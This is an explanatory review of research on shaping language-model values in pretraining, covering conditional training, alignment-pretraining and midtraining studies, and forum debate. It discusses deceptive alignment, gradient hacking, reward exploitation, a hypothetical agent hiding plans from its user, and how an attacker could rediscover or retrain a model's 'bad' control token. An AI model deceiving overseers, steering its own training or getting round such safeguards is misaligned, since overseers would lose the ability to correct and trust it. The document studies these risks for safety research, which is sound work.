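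They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, the last part of base-model training, which uses higher-quality data. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

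The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The team had another AI model write 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material on AI safety, and generated thousands of synthetic training documents about the situation in each. The same AI model wrote the other 1,503 questions from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered those. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

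| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% matters most, because none of the model's training text was written for those questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned answer to 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The good examples lowered the average score on seven capability tests by up to 4 percentage points. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to see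 how much of the difference was due to chance.

This shows that a small share of the pretraining text can affect how a model answers after post-training. It is only indirect evidence for PHF, which scores text already in the pretraining data. Post-training was also a weak baseline, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues say that this mismatch complicates the comparison, and better-matched examples might have narrowed the gap. The models also only had to pick one of two answers, which is very different from acting over many steps with real tools.

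The study also weakens the case for adding feedback from the start. Adding the good examples only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. In another version, the team added them during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the examples throughout.

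After post-training, the model given extra documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was better aligned than the unfiltered model, which is the opposite of what the Fresh Start Hypothesis would predict. But when the team added such documents late in base training, some of the harm survived post-training.

### When bad text makes correction easier

Tice and colleagues suggest that their odd result may have the same cause as an earlier finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of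 one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The 4chan model started out more toxic but ended up less toxic under every correction, though only slightly with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of steering began to shrink once forum posts made up more than about 10% of the training data.

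Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a correction can suppress it without disturbing much else. As evidence, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in a 4chan-trained model. If so, early exposure to bad text helps with later correction. That is hard to reconcile with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, but it is consistent with the other half of the 2023 argument, that bad text should stay in the training data.

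In the same study, labels worked less well on prompts designed to provoke toxic continuations. One of the comparison methods, which is close to conditional training, labeled each text as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it. This reduced toxicity to 19.0 on the prompts in the table, but only to 30.1 on the provocative prompts. On those prompts, the clean model with no correction scored 31.2, and the 4chan model with weak steering scored 20.1.

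### Matching the data

Separating the effect of timing from that of quantity requires giving two models the same material at different times. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging their content by a written list of values. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining. Both were trained on exactly the same tokens and had identical post-training.

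The early version followed the list of values more closely. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Midtraining alone brought no improvement on these dilemmas. The early version's advantage on them grew from about 4 percentage points, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points at the larger scale. Midtraining did as well or better at making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests.

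This is the cleanest evidence for the 2023 claim, though it concerns added comments, not labels. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character that the comments had established. The result also seems at odds with the success of midtraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. A possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems making the same kind of choice as in the test, which a model may learn quickly. The comments were about ordinary web pages, so a model had to infer what they implied for an AI in a dilemma.

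Values from midtraining can also be easy to overwrite. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters and a fictional job, choosing ships for trade runs. They midtrained the largest model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for choosing, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

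Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a model of 26 billion parameters, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning in post-training, so their 9% result might not hold if it were added. But Baines and colleagues taught the charter only in midtraining, and a model that had read about it from the start might have retained it better.

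## What the method could contribute to alignment

The 2023 experiments measured insults, private data and poorly formatted Python code, but the accompanying forum post is about far more capable systems. In it, Korbak and colleagues argue that several properties of conditional training make serious failures less likely. They call these conclusions hypotheses, and for most of them their paper offers some evidence but no proof.

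Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, have since debated the case. Roger Dearnaley makes the most ambitious version of it in *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), arguing that developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment and instead include clearly labelled examples of good and bad behaviour in the pretraining data.

### Imitation without a reward to maximise

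Unlike RLHF, conditional training doesn't train a model to maximize reward. Korbak and colleagues compare it to quantilization, a proposal in which an AI chooses at random from, say, the best 5% of its options instead of taking the best one. An option that a faulty scorer wildly overrates is then no more likely to be chosen than any other in that 5%.

Ideal RLHF with a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a text relative to one that scores a point lower by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Ideal conditional training keeps the relative odds of two sentences labeled "good" the same as in the training data, however much their scores differ. If 5% of sentences are "good", it can make no sentence more than 20 times as probable as it was in the training data.

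That limit gets looser as the text gets longer. If labels were independent, only about one in 10 trillion ten-sentence texts would be "good" throughout, so those texts could become 10 trillion times as probable. Labels in real documents tend to cluster, which makes the true factor much smaller. But the guarantee is still weakest for long texts, such as plans for complicated tasks.

The post also argues that the model remains a predictor of web text, which makes it easier to reason about than a model trained by reinforcement learning. People's writing is diverse and inconsistent, but it rarely favours catastrophe. Korbak's own thesis showed that RLHF with a KL penalty also amounts to updating the pretrained model on evidence, so the contrast with RLHF is less sharp than it sounds. The post responds that it is far less clear what the evidence is in RLHF. With pretraining on human feedback,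 developers can at least read the sentences labelled "good" to see what the label means.

Korbak and colleagues concede that a model that predicts text well can also imitate malicious characters, and they expect predictable behaviour only for prompts that resemble the training text. One of Dearnaley's critics objected that a prompt asking a model to act as a capable agent is quite far from ordinary web text. Dearnaley replied that people who want predictable behaviour shouldn't use such prompts, but a company that sells agents can't easily follow that advice.

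The post also suggests that the method may make deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and training a model on the simple, short-sighted objective of predicting the next token may make such long-term goals less likely. But ordinary pretraining has the same objective, so this is no advantage over MLE. Other LessWrong commenters doubted that a short-sighted objective produces a short-sighted model. Much of the training text was written by people with long-term plans, and a model that imitates them well may learn to plan as they do.

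### Training data the model cannot influence

A model trained only with PHF cannot influence its own training data, because the text is fixed before training begins. In RLHF, the model learns from text it has just generated, which creates two risks discussed in the post: the model's outputs may gradually change the data it learns from, and the model may deliberately produce outputs that steer its own training, which is called gradient hacking.

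This is the strongest of the safety arguments because it follows from the procedure and doesn't require guessing what the model has learned. But it holds only while the model learns from that dataset. If the developer then uses reinforcement learning, the model again learns from its own outputs.

Dearnaley proposes avoiding reinforcement learning for alignment altogether. He describes it as a contest in which the model finds and exploits any flaw in the ratings, and he thinks nobody can build a rater reliable enough for a model smarter than people. Imitation involves no such contest, and if 1% of the training examples are bad, he expects roughly 1% of the behaviour to be bad, at least in familiar situations.

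Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning may be the only way to make AI very capable, whatever one uses for alignment. His example was an AI that invents a new kind of business and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Dearnaley proposed replacing reinforcement learning by turning the rater into a classifier that marks each recorded attempt as good enough or not, pretraining on the labelled records, and then asking the model for "good" attempts. Byrnes objected that there are no records of a business nobody has tried. People also have far too many thoughts to write them all down, so even a successful founder couldn't supply the data.

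Byrnes then gave the example of a chess variant he had just made up, which he thought a computer could master only through reinforcement learning. Another reader pointed out that an old-fashioned chess program with edited rules would probably be enough. Byrnes conceded this but said that Go would have been a better example. Dearnaley accepted that reinforcement learning makes some things easier but remained unsure whether it is ever strictly necessary.

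Developers have in practice sided with Byrnes. He noted in 2025 that companies were already using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to make their models better at mathematics. In 2026 it is a standard part of training frontier models to reason and work as agents, so the offline guarantee doesn't cover the finished models.

Pretraining could still affect what reinforcement learning does to a model. One of Dearnaley's critics defended reinforcement learning by arguing that it mainly strengthens good behaviour the model already produces. If so, the behaviour that pretraining makes likely matters a great deal. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it comes from midtraining. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, most of the benefit of teaching a model a charter disappeared when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning.

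### Learning from bad text without writing it

Korbak and colleagues think that conditional training separates what a model knows from what it tends to write, and the GLUE results fit this.

Knowledge seems to pass between the "good" and "bad" modes. When a reader asked whether deliberately corrupting the "bad" sentences would make the model less capable in "good" mode, Korbak guessed that it would, though he said the team hadn't systematically compared the two modes' capabilities. This sharing of knowledge is useful when the aim is to stop a model from insulting people, but it is a drawback when the knowledge itself is dangerous. A model that has read how to make a poison under the label "bad" still knows how to make it, so filtering suits that case better.

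Someone could misuse a conditionally trained model by giving it the "bad" token. One reader suggested deleting the token before releasing the model, so that an attacker would have to rediscover the numbers that represent it inside the network. Korbak agreed and said that a developer could even block the whole corresponding direction in the model's internal activity. If people can use the model only through a company's website, stopping them from entering the token may be enough. If the parameters are public, an attacker could presumably train a replacement token on a small sample of toxic text, so deleting the original would only delay them. An attacker may not even need the token, since the red-teaming in 2023 drew some toxic text from conditionally trained models with ordinary prompts.

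### Errors in the labels

A reward function passes its errors on to the model. Dearnaley accepts this but thinks even 90% reliability would be enough to build on, because several AIs could check one another's work or vote. If three models each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But models trained on the same mislabelled text will often make the same mistakes, which voting does little to correct.

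A commenter named Seth similarly argued that a dataset of behaviour people like would contain much the same material that RLHF rewards, so a model could learn from either to agree with people and flatter them.

Some labels may also be right for one model and wrong for another. One commenter's example is an AI that emails a politician to argue for action on climate change. The email seems harmless if the AI has roughly human ability, but a much more capable AI might send it because it foresees that the email will distract the politician from regulating AI. A classifier that sees only the email can't distinguish the two cases.

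Korbak and colleagues hope that better oversight will produce better labels. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge decide. PHF could use these labels, but it doesn't help produce them.

### Cost and the amount of RLHF saved

Labelling a whole corpus takes a manageable amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the same model on it. A scorer as large as the model being trained, which is roughly what the toxicity experiment used, would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A scorer a hundredth of that size would add about 0.3%, and the developer can reuse the labels in later runs.

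Mistakes in the labels are harder to correct than in fine-tuning, because the developer has to pretrain the model again if the labels turn out to encourage the wrong behaviour. Dearnaley suggests refining the data through fine-tuning experiments, which take less compute, and moving to pretraining once they work. This assumes that data that works late in training also works early, and the studies of timing give reason to doubt that it always does.

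Korbak and colleagues proposed that conditional training could reduce the amount of RLHF needed to make a model helpful and harmless, and they considered this alone a strong reason to develop it. They didn't expect PHF to replace RLHF, and thought it would probably need more feedback to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. Asked about scarce labels, Korbak said the practical approach was to train a reward model on human judgments, as RLHF does. Collecting those judgments would then cost the same for both methods.

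This is the most modest of the post's claims and probably the most useful, but the 2023 paper didn't test it. A test would apply increasing amounts of RLHF to a conditionally trained model and an ordinary one, and compare how much each needs to reach the same standard. It would also have to check whether the two models behave equally well on problems the RLHF didn't cover, since needing less feedback is of little use if the resulting model is more brittle.

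### How far the argument convinced its readers

Dearnaley draws a much larger conclusion from the same ideas. He thinks language models already learn a detailed picture of human values from what people write, which largely solves outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right objective. If labelled pretraining can then make a model act on those values, inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective and nothing else, becomes a matter of curating data, which developers know how to do. He admits that the technique would work equally well for instilling bad values.

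His evidence was the 2023 paper and *Safety Pretraining* by Maini and colleagues. A commenter named Baram found the results of *Safety Pretraining* disappointing. Training on school mathematics brought the standard model's attack success rate back to 88% of its level before safety training, while the safety-pretrained model with filtered generation returned to 72% of its own, lower level. Baram concluded that the safety-pretrained model had mostly started from a better position and that its safety training was only slightly harder to undo. Dearnaley answered that it was still the safest model at every stage. Both are right about the numbers, but Baram's comparison matters more for the claim that early training makes good behaviour durable. A developer choosing between finished models would care most about the final attack success rate.

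Seth objected mainly that an aligned language model doesn't guarantee an aligned agent, because an agent that keeps learning will form new goals and reinterpret old ones. It might conclude that it should hide its plans from a user who wouldn't like how it is making money. Seth still considered the approach a useful part of a larger effort. Another commenter said that "solved" should mean robust to superintelligence, and Dearnaley changed his title from a statement with a question mark to a question.

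An earlier LessWrong commenter went further than Dearnaley and thought that PHF, even in its imperfect 2023 form, would avoid existential risk almost entirely. The commenter cited its short-sighted objective and steady improvement with more data, and read the private-data result as a sign that one could train an AI not to seek power. That result is far too weak to support this conclusion, since it showed only that a small model had learned to write fewer names and phone numbers. Another participant replied that the main danger had always been the reinforcement learning that turns pure text predictors into agents, rather than the predictors themselves. In this participant's view, PHF might give that process a better starting point, but it wouldn't solve inner alignment or the problem of overseeing systems whose work people can't easily check. The first commenter later admitted to overclaiming.

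A reviewer on the forum later estimated a 1 in 5,000 chance that the post's general ideas will prove necessary for humans to flourish. Very few ideas would score much higher, because a method can be useful without being necessary. Even so, the reviewer had come to think the post more important than at first, having grown worried about conflicts between goals learned in pretraining and goals added later.

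### What developers have published

Google added control tokens to part of PaLM 2's pretraining data, which is close to the 2023 method. More recent work at Anthropic has focused on what a model can learn from explanations and examples of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

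Those documents and stories resemble the ones that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining, and they involve no "good" and "bad" labels on ordinary text. So the results support the idea that instructive text can shape a model's behavior, but they provide little evidence about conditional training itself.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Conditional training could fail in the same way. A model may learn what "good" means in a forum comment without learning how to behave when it is running a company's servers.
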